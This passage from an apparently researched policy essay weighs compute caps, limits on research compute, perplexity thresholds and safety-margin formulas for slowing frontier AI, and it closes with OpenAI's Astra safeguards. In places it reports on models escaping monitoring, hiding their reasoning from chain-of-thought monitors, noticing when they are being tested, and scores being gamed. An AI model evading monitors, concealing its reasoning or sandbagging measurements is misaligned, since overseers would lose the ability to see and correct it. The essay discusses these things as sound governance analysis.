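The range from 3 to 40 is already too wide to show what a two-year-old cap permits. Epoch AI's figures also come from language models from 2012 to 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning and before AI did much of the research. Anthropic's ordinary year, which is an illustration rather than a measurement, implies that the compute needed halves about every seven and a half months, which agrees with the central estimate.

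The last row is the most troubling for the strategy. In Anthropic's ordinary year, a hard cap would remove the growth in training compute and leave only the threefold gain from algorithms, which is half the usual pace. If AI has doubled the pace, the 27-fold gain from algorithms alone equals a year and a half of ordinary progress, so even with the cap, progress would be faster than it was before AI began to help.

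This is probably too pessimistic. Researchers may need large training runs to discover which methods work at large scale, so a cap should also slow their work on algorithms. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly, because society may also get better at defending itself. Better defenses help more against cyberattacks than against a model that can build its own successor.

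### What a training count misses

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses for inference, when it answers questions or works as an agent after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that extra inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. The gain is limited because performance levels off until researchers find ways to use the extra compute. For example, a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more inference compute might waste most of it. But finding ways to use the extra compute is AI research, which a model at the AI research threshold can do.

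A company can also run many copies of its model. The 200-billion-parameter model above needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write a token. Ten thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second for a year, would use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as its training used. A training cap would not count any of these operations, even though the copies could greatly speed up the company's progress by doing AI research.

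Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, creates another gap. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, describes how the smaller model could be nearly as capable as the larger one while staying under 10²⁵ operations. The EU can still use benchmarks and other technical tools to classify such a model as high-impact, but then it depends on capability tests again.

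Distillation is a bigger problem for a reporting line than for a cap, because somebody must first train the teacher, and a cap would forbid training any new teacher above the limit. The exception is when a developer has a model think about many problems at length, then trains its successor on the best answers. The developer could repeat this several times, and each model might improve on its teacher without any single training run exceeding the cap.

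A broader count could include all this. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that proposes global limits on training and inference compute, describes one in its appendix. It starts from a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. By that definition, the teacher's training would count towards the student's total. This would close the distillation gap, but the developer would have to trace the history of all its training data, and an auditor could no longer calculate the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

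### Compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. When she wrote, no deployed model met the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order on AI, which has since lapsed. She inferred that the threshold was based on a belief that larger models would bring unforeseen dangers, and that it did little about the harms of existing models. She concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

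Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a compute threshold. They treat it as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests then determine which safeguards those models need. A filter has to be cheap, available early and hard to evade, and compute meets these conditions better than anything else they considered. Capability tests come late, take a lot of work and can easily miss an ability. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

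The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't want it to determine which safeguards a developer must use. Hooker's objections are strongest against rules that do use compute this way, such as a hard cap. Her point about unforeseen dangers is less of a problem for using the last measurable threshold as the trigger, since that strategy is meant to prepare for abilities nobody has observed.

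Compute is harder to defend as a filter above the last measurable threshold, because the defence assumes that good tests will follow. Heim and Koessler would let regulators impose precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the safeguards can be removed if the model proves not to need them. Tests can help to show this below expert level, but above that level no test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the precautions would stay in place indefinitely. If the precaution is a halt, the filter becomes a cap on compute, and Hooker's criticism applies in full.

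### Limiting the compute that goes into research

A cap on training runs leaves a company free to keep improving its algorithms. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has used yet. These methods could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when regulators next approve a training run, and thieves could take them before then. Lifland therefore wants to limit the compute a company spends on AI research, including its experiments and the AI agents that run them.

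In the system Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable. It would publish the audited totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%.

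*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would cut research from 64% of the company's compute to 15%, leaving about 23% of the previous research compute. By this formula, progress would slow to about 52% of its previous pace if labour stayed the same. The real slowdown should be larger, because AI agents supply much of the labour and their compute counts towards the cap.

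Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If this is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figures imply.

A percentage cap becomes less restrictive as the company buys more chips. If its total compute triples each year, then after about 16 months 15% of the new total will equal 64% of the original total. Research would still have much less compute than it would without the cap, but more than on the day the cap began. Larsen and Dean think the year their proposal might gain is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate something more durable.

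Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they concede that the category is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. A company could mislabel its projects or do the work on rented chips the auditor doesn't know about. Larsen and Dean think extra checks could keep the error at about 6% under serious pressure to cheat. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows.

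A research limit can work with or without a capability trigger. IFP, a think tank, prefers a conditional version. If automated research passes a risk threshold, policymakers would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to serving customers or safety work. This version suits the strategy well because the last measurable threshold can be the trigger and the compute limit can be the safeguard. Lifland also describes an unconditional version, such as a 10% cap throughout the period of rapid progress. That version would still work if every capability test failed, but it would slow research even if the research turned out to be harmless.

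The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that others can inspect, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a full pause. The plan still uses capability measurements to check whether the limits are working.

Supporters of slower development disagree about whether compute is the best thing to restrict. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as a deployment lag, which keeps new models out of AI research for some months, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block the internal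 use of new models.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises a different objection, that a company could find the extra compute for safety without cutting capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking the extra safety compute from customers, with most of the effort early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

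This is nearly the reverse of Larsen and Dean's illustration, in which customers receive most of the compute taken from capabilities research. The starting risks are assumptions, though, and the result holds only if more safety research reliably makes AI safer. It also comes from a model in which regulators limit how long they may delay any capability, so it is weak evidence about a long halt. If safety research needs years of thought more than chips, slowing capabilities would matter much more.

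A limit on research compute applies to companies rather than individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, had already argued for regulating the large companies that build frontier models, because rules tied to a model's training compute may quickly become outdated. Regulating companies also suits automated AI research better, since the danger comes from everything a company does with its models and chips. For example, a company could speed up its research with ten modest models, none of which crosses a threshold on its own.

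### Keeping a cap up to date

Regulators could lower a training cap over time so that it stays effective as algorithms improve. A schedule fixed in advance needs no new tests, but someone must guess how fast that improvement will be. Given the range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, the guess could be off by a factor of more than 12 after two years. Lowering the cap at the fastest rate might forbid runs well below the intended level of ability, and lowering it at the slowest rate might allow runs far above it.

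The number of developers also complicates the choice of threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler note that regulators might therefore want to raise a reporting threshold to avoid burdening small companies and universities, while better algorithms give them a reason to lower it. They mention a threshold that moves automatically with the largest model. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI developer where Hooker then worked, favours dynamic thresholds. A threshold tied to the largest model would keep reporting focused on the leading developers, but it would not work as a cap, because it would rise whenever the leader trained a larger model.

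Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the cap using a broad set of capability tests, lowering it when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. The experts would still have to measure capability, but the task would be easier. They could measure how much compute current methods need to match last year's model, using tests that people still understand. They would not have to recognise a superhuman researcher or decide where danger begins.

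The same comparison gives effective compute. If a new method reaches an old model's performance with a quarter of the operations, it is four times as efficient, so a cap on effective compute would allow it only a quarter as many operations. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. An auditor would need access to developers' best methods, which they keep secret, and enough chips to repeat the older training runs.

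Even a careful comparison covers only abilities that already exist. A method that is four times as efficient at reproducing last year's model might be ten times as efficient at producing next year's, or no more efficient than the old method. The measured gain can also depend on the test, since a method may improve programming much more than judgment. To extend the comparison beyond the level of human experts, an auditor needs a measure that can still show improvement after models surpass them, which is the main attraction of perplexity.

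## Limiting perplexity instead of capability

A perplexity test compares a model's predictions with a text, so it needs no human experts. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers use perplexity to set shared limits. Lower perplexity means a better model, so developers would promise not to train a model that scores below an agreed minimum.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. At each point in the text, testers look up the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

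*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *L* is the log-perplexity, also known as pre-training loss, and the perplexity is e^*L*. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is the log-perplexity, about 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

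Developers take this measurement on the base model, which is the model after pre-training but before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. A more efficient training method achieves lower perplexity with the same number of operations, so a perplexity limit works like a cap on effective compute that adjusts as algorithms improve. The auditor doesn't need to know the developer's secret methods or repeat any old training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

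A developer can also forecast the log-perplexity of a large training run from smaller runs, so it would usually know in advance whether the large run would cross the limit. If the forecast was wrong, the developer could stop the run partway.

### OpenAI's scores and the proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to compress a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. Compressing text and predicting it amount to the same thing, because predictable text takes less space to store. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, for example, could compress text to about 1.1 bits per token.

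OpenAI scored 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The table uses the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and adds the average probability (a geometric mean) that each figure implies for the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
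|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

GPT-3.5 and a model that makes mathematical discoveries differ by only ten percentage points, because much of any text is easy to predict and improvements on the few hard tokens barely change the average.

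Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki also wants shared rules for testing models in the 0.68–0.70 range and trying to break their safety cases. These rules would be in place by the time anyone first uses such a model. The measure would work the same way if AI did all the research.

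Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear in that range and admits that developers may not be testing for them. He expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to notice more often when they are being tested. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or when it should take effect. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders adopted the general idea in their proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

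The scores have improved much faster since February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted one straight line to the scores before then and another to the scores after. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

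This doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI may have fixed its problems with pre-training, applied its accumulated research and used computing power it already had. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The cause matters a great deal for a threshold on the rate of progress, because a backlog of research can be applied only once. It matters much less for a limit on perplexity itself, because a model that reaches 0.70 is equally capable either way.

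### How much progress would continue under a limit

A perplexity limit doesn't restrict anything a developer does after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a limit at GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed.

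In another case, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they were released nearly three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began rising faster in April 2024, between those releases, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A developer tracking only perplexity would have thought that progress had almost stopped while it was speeding up.

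Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November, estimated how much progress of this kind a limit would leave. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted an equation of this form to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

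ECI = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *t*

Here *L* is the base model's log-perplexity and *t* is the finished model's release date. The coefficient *b* is negative because models with lower perplexity score higher, and *c* measures how much higher later models score even when their base models are no better at prediction. The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in the scores.

Ivanov found that *c* was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. A perplexity limit would hold *L* constant and leave only the gain from *c*, so progress would continue at 6.9/13.3, or 52%, of the usual pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov points out that halving the pace is better than nothing and might be the right amount.

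Ivanov concludes that a limit could "at most" halve the pace. Companies would put more money and researchers into reinforcement learning and into giving models more time to think if pre-training were restricted, so capabilities would probably grow by more than 6.9 points a year. Automated research could raise the figure further. If AI doubled the pace of progress after pre-training, models under the limit would gain 13.8 points a year, slightly more than the best open-weight models gained without a limit.

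The estimate could also be too high. Some open-weight models learn from the output of stronger closed models. If those closed models had better base models, part of the gain that Ivanov attributes to work after pre-training came from the closed models' pre-training, and a limit on every developer would stop that part. The calculation also compares the average gain across all 19 models, including small ones, with the trend among only the best. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit, so 52% is a rough guide to how much a limit would miss.

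Before OpenAI's proposal, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already made the general point that laws built around pre-training were losing their basis because companies were turning to reasoning when the model runs. The paper also described growing evidence that pre-training might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's 2026 scores contradict the second claim, but the first still applies to any limit based on pre-training alone.

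According to Lorica's summary, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, worries that a limit on pre-training would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train, which would create the same software overhang as a cap on training runs.

### Comparing scores between companies

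Companies' models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their perplexity scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit than they are.

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, and the other into 320 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.625 per token. Both totals are 200 (250 × 0.80 and 320 × 0.625), so the models predict the text equally well. But if the limit were 0.70 per token, only the second model would break it by falling below it. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes the problem, because both models then score 0.2. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI employees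 said that the adjustment is easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal. OpenAI's chart may need the same correction, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The choice of text is harder to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may make them look better than they are in general. Ivanov's main result was nearly the same on web text, code and a mixture of other material, which suggests that the choice matters little. This is reassuring about the method, but Ivanov tested only open-weight models, so the results can't confirm OpenAI's curve.

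Ord also worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Another developer's scores would help settle the question. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, noting that the company had said it preferred capability tests but had not named one. Four days later, on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but says a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other rules would have to offset.

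A shared limit would need new text that no developer had trained on, preferably from several subjects. OpenAI's private code wouldn't work, because rivals couldn't test their models on it unless OpenAI shared it, and nobody outside OpenAI could check that it had been kept out of training. The auditor would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly.

### Making a score look worse

A perplexity limit would make companies want worse scores, whereas they usually want better ones. As an extreme example, Ivanov describes a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

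A company could cheat less obviously by lowering the probability of every correct token by 5%. This would raise log-perplexity by about 0.05, because −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, so a model that really scored 0.69 would appear to score 0.74. Its first choice of token would hardly ever change. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, a 0.05 difference is about four months of progress.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks perplexity is very easy to game for this reason. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a known text. An auditor who had the model could detect an even reduction like the one above by rescaling the probabilities and scoring the model again. It would be much harder to catch a company that had left certain kinds of text out of training because it expected them in the test. The auditor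 could also look for models that did far better on capability tests than their perplexity implied, though a breakthrough in reinforcement learning would produce the same gap.

### Where to put the limit

As with a capability index, a developer can't tell from a perplexity score which level is dangerous, even if the score is honest and comparable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. The same problem applies to Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range. The problem also goes beyond prediction, because two models with about the same perplexity, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, can differ enormously in what they can do. A developer that had used GPT-4 safely could not have concluded that every model with the same score was safe.

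A small step in perplexity may not be a small step in ability. Perplexity fell by only 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model that produced new mathematics, so a step of 0.05 would cover a third of that fall, before counting anything reinforcement learning added. Developers may therefore still need to predict capabilities even if, as supporters can suggest, they set the limit just below the perplexity of today's best models and lower it in small steps.

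A link between perplexity and danger could help to set the limit. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without writing out their reasoning. Such models are harder to supervise by reading their chain of thought. OpenAI has already published how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning, and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same.

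With that information, developers could decide how long a task they would let a model complete without visible reasoning, then work out the corresponding perplexity. This would give the perplexity limit a meaning and tie it directly to Pachocki's milestone, a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would need to redo the calculation whenever they changed a model's design, because some designs let models do more reasoning internally at the same perplexity.

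The same link complicates Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning. If a perplexity limit pushed companies towards longer written reasoning, monitors would have more to read. But reinforcement learning might teach models to pursue the wrong goals, or to write reasoning that hides what they are doing. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

### Perplexity as one trigger among several

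Ajeya Cotra, whose analysis found the sevenfold acceleration, considers perplexity a natural measure to track and limit in many possible schemes for slowing AI. Cotra supports using it even if it isn't enough by itself, and Pachocki also wants to combine it with other measurements.

Perplexity suits decisions that a developer can easily reverse, such as when to run a new round of tests. Anthropic's first policy scheduled these rounds by effective compute. A developer could instead run one whenever log-perplexity had fallen by another 0.02. That would have meant a round about every 11 months at OpenAI's average pace from 2022 to early 2026, and would mean one about every seven weeks at the pace since then.

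That schedule would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A second trigger based on a capability index, such as a gain of five points, would have caught it. Either trigger would be enough to start a new round of tests.

Perplexity is weaker as the sole trigger for a halt, because it misses later gains from reinforcement learning. A compute limit could restrict the scale of that training, but not improvements in its methods. Stein-Perlman, like Lifland, would rather restrict the computing power used for research. A perplexity limit could supplement such a restriction, since measuring perplexity would show whether base models were still improving under it.

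Developers can use perplexity to schedule tests before they agree on a text or a unit. Mowshowitz argues that, at first, the change from one model to the next within a company matters more than the comparison between companies. Each developer could therefore start with its own private text, provided it commits to the text and the size of the step before it sees the next model's score.

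## How early to act, and what acting early costs

A developer can lose much more by halting too early than by running an extra round of tests too early, which wastes a few weeks of staff time. The timing of the strongest safeguards therefore needs a better justification than the timing of extra tests. The main argument for acting at the last measurable threshold is about what a developer gains by waiting.

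### What waiting is worth

A developer that waits for one more round of tests may learn that it doesn't need to halt, but it risks harm in the meantime. Once tests can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the developer still runs that risk by waiting but learns nothing about whether it needs to halt.

Suppose a halt costs 100 units, the next model has a 30% chance of being dangerous enough to need one, and the developer would halt now if it had no further evidence. If it first runs a perfect test, it halts only when the model is dangerous, at an average cost of 30 units. Waiting for the test therefore saves 70 units on average, and is worthwhile if the expected harm during the test is less than that. If the test catches every dangerous model but also flags 60% of harmless ones, the developer halts 72% of the time and waiting saves only 28 units. If the test flags every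 model, waiting saves nothing.

The case for waiting therefore weakens gradually as tests get noisier, and better tests can restore it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Cybersecurity tests are fairly easy to renew because people keep finding new software flaws, but tests of open-ended AI research are much harder to renew.

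Even if a developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting postpones the losses from a halt, and people can use better models in the meantime. The argument therefore removes one reason for waiting, but it doesn't prove that a developer should halt when tests run out. The developer still has to compare the likely harm from waiting with the losses from halting.

### Why not act earlier still

If it is good to act when the tests run out, it might be better to act sooner. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. They would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

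Some people think that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. If they are right, even a perfect next round of tests would be of little use, because no plausible result would change the decision. Anyone who wants to wait for the last measurable threshold has to believe that a good result would justify continuing development.

Others may wait because they expect safeguards to improve. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. The argument about tests covers only the ability to evaluate risk. If a developer's safeguards were improving faster than its models, it could have a good reason to wait even without working tests, although it would struggle to show that its safeguards were improving faster.

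Evidence also comes from sources other than tests. OpenAI learned about its models' abilities from the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. METR learned a lot about Anthropic's pace from interviews and internal data. A developer can also see how much work its agents complete and how often they break rules.

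Evidence from incidents will still be available after the last useful test, but developers get it only after a safeguard has failed. That is tolerable if small failures come before large ones, but a model that hides its actions well might cause no small failures that anyone notices.

Other evidence takes too long to collect. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model tested at the start of a six-month study has about a third of the newest model's time horizon by the end.

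A developer should stop waiting and apply the strongest safeguards once no further evidence is likely to change its decision in time. If the developer has good internal evidence, that point could come at a capability level above the last measurable threshold. Lifland thinks that point has already passed.

### How much margin to leave

Even a developer with good reasons to wait has to act before its models become dangerous, because safeguards take time to install and measurements can be wrong. The safety margin, the distance between the trigger and the level believed dangerous, has to cover both:

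safety margin = 2^(*T*/*d*) × *e*

trigger = *D* / safety margin

Here *D* is the time horizon at which danger begins, *T* is the time needed to install the safeguards, and *d* is how long horizons take to double. The measurement error is *e*, so an *e* of 2 means the true horizon may be twice the measured one.

Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of two months, or about 330 working hours, the level at which a critic of OpenAI's framework proposed a halt. Nobody knows whether this is the right level. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and a plausible starting assumption is that measurements could be off by a factor of two. If the safeguards take six months to install, horizons grow 3.2 times in the meantime. Multiplying that growth by the measurement error gives a safety margin of about 6.3, which puts the trigger at about 52 hours. If installation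 takes twelve months, the margin is about 20 and the trigger falls to about 16 hours. Public models have already reached up to 27 hours.

Allowing for a twofold error may not be enough, because the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate that Cotra reported. The table shows the trigger for a twofold error and for a 5.5-fold error.

| Time to install safeguards | Growth in that time | Trigger with twofold error | Trigger with 5.5-fold error |
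|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 93 hours | 34 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 52 hours | 19 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 16 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 months | 102 times | 1.6 hours | 35 minutes |

With a twofold error, a developer should already have started on any safeguard that takes more than about nine and a half months. Security against states is the clearest example. Clymer and colleagues expect most such practices to need more than two years of preparation, so in this illustration the developer should have started in 2025. If it started today, the best public models would reach the assumed danger level in about 13 months, and the security would be ready 11 months after that.

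The trigger also has to leave time to notice that a model has crossed it. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six because frequent rounds left its staff less time to be thorough. That was probably sensible, but a model that crosses the trigger just after one round might go unnoticed for almost six months. If installation takes six months, adding another six for detection lowers the trigger from 52 hours to 16.

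The doubling time may also shrink. If horizons began doubling every 1.8 months, six months of preparation would need the margin that twelve months needs now. This is quite likely if AI is speeding up AI research, so a developer should use the shortest doubling time it finds plausible instead of the latest measured one.

The biggest weakness of the calculation is the assumed danger level, because developers have no test to show which level is right. If danger begins at one month of work instead of two, the trigger drops from 52 hours to 26, which public models have passed. If danger begins at a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, the trigger rises to about 315 hours.

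The formula also has the odd implication that the strongest safeguard, a halt, could come last. A developer can stop training within days, so the margin needs to cover little more than measurement error, and the trigger could be as high as 165 hours. But METR may not be able to measure a 165-hour horizon reliably, so the developer should halt at either the formula's trigger or the highest horizon it can still measure, whichever is lower. The last measurable threshold matters for a halt because the developer can't measure progress beyond it, even if it would have had enough time to stop later.

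### Comparing the harm with the cost

A simple rule is to act if the probability of harm from waiting, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of acting:

*p* × *H* > *C*

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the harm is valued at $200 billion and a halt would cost $2 billion. The developer should then halt if waiting adds more than a 1% chance of that harm. If the harm were valued at $20 trillion, the developer should halt if waiting adds more than a 0.01% chance.

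The rule can't help anyone choose a trigger if people treat the harm as unlimited, as they may be tempted to do with human extinction. Any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice, so the rule would give the same answer at every level of ability. It would have required a halt years ago, when models could barely write a paragraph, because nobody could have proved that the chance of catastrophe was exactly zero.

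A rule that treats any chance of unlimited harm as decisive both requires a halt and forbids it, because a halt might let a less careful developer take the lead and cause the same harm. Pascal's wager has the same flaw. An infinite reward makes any chance that God exists a decisive reason to believe, but any chance of a god who punishes believers would be just as decisive a reason not to.

A better rule compares the total risk in both cases:

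(*p* if waiting − *p* if acting) × *H* > *C*

Suppose waiting carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. Halting lowers the risk from the developer's own models to 1%, but it also lets rivals get ahead, which adds 0.7 percentage points. The total risk falls to 1.7%, and if the catastrophe would be harmful enough, that reduction outweighs the losses from halting. If rivals add 1.2 points instead, halting raises the total risk to 2.2%, and the case against it grows with the size of the harm.

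If Grace is right that stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much, society should accept many false alarms. But a halt also has to reduce total risk, and whether it does depends on what everyone else does.

### What acting early on Astra cost

OpenAI's work on Astra in August and September 2026 gives some idea of the downsides of acting early in practice. That work concerned a cybersecurity threshold, not an AI research one, and some of the measures were a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

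OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its framework says the company will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. OpenAI accordingly paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

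On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but gave no dollar figure.

It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which is much less than 20% of a company's total compute. For example, if the monitored work used 30% of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 6%.

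OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, that Astra was Critical. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), less than four weeks after the warning.

The safeguards also burdened users. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, so some people who defend computer systems had to wait for a tool that could have helped them.

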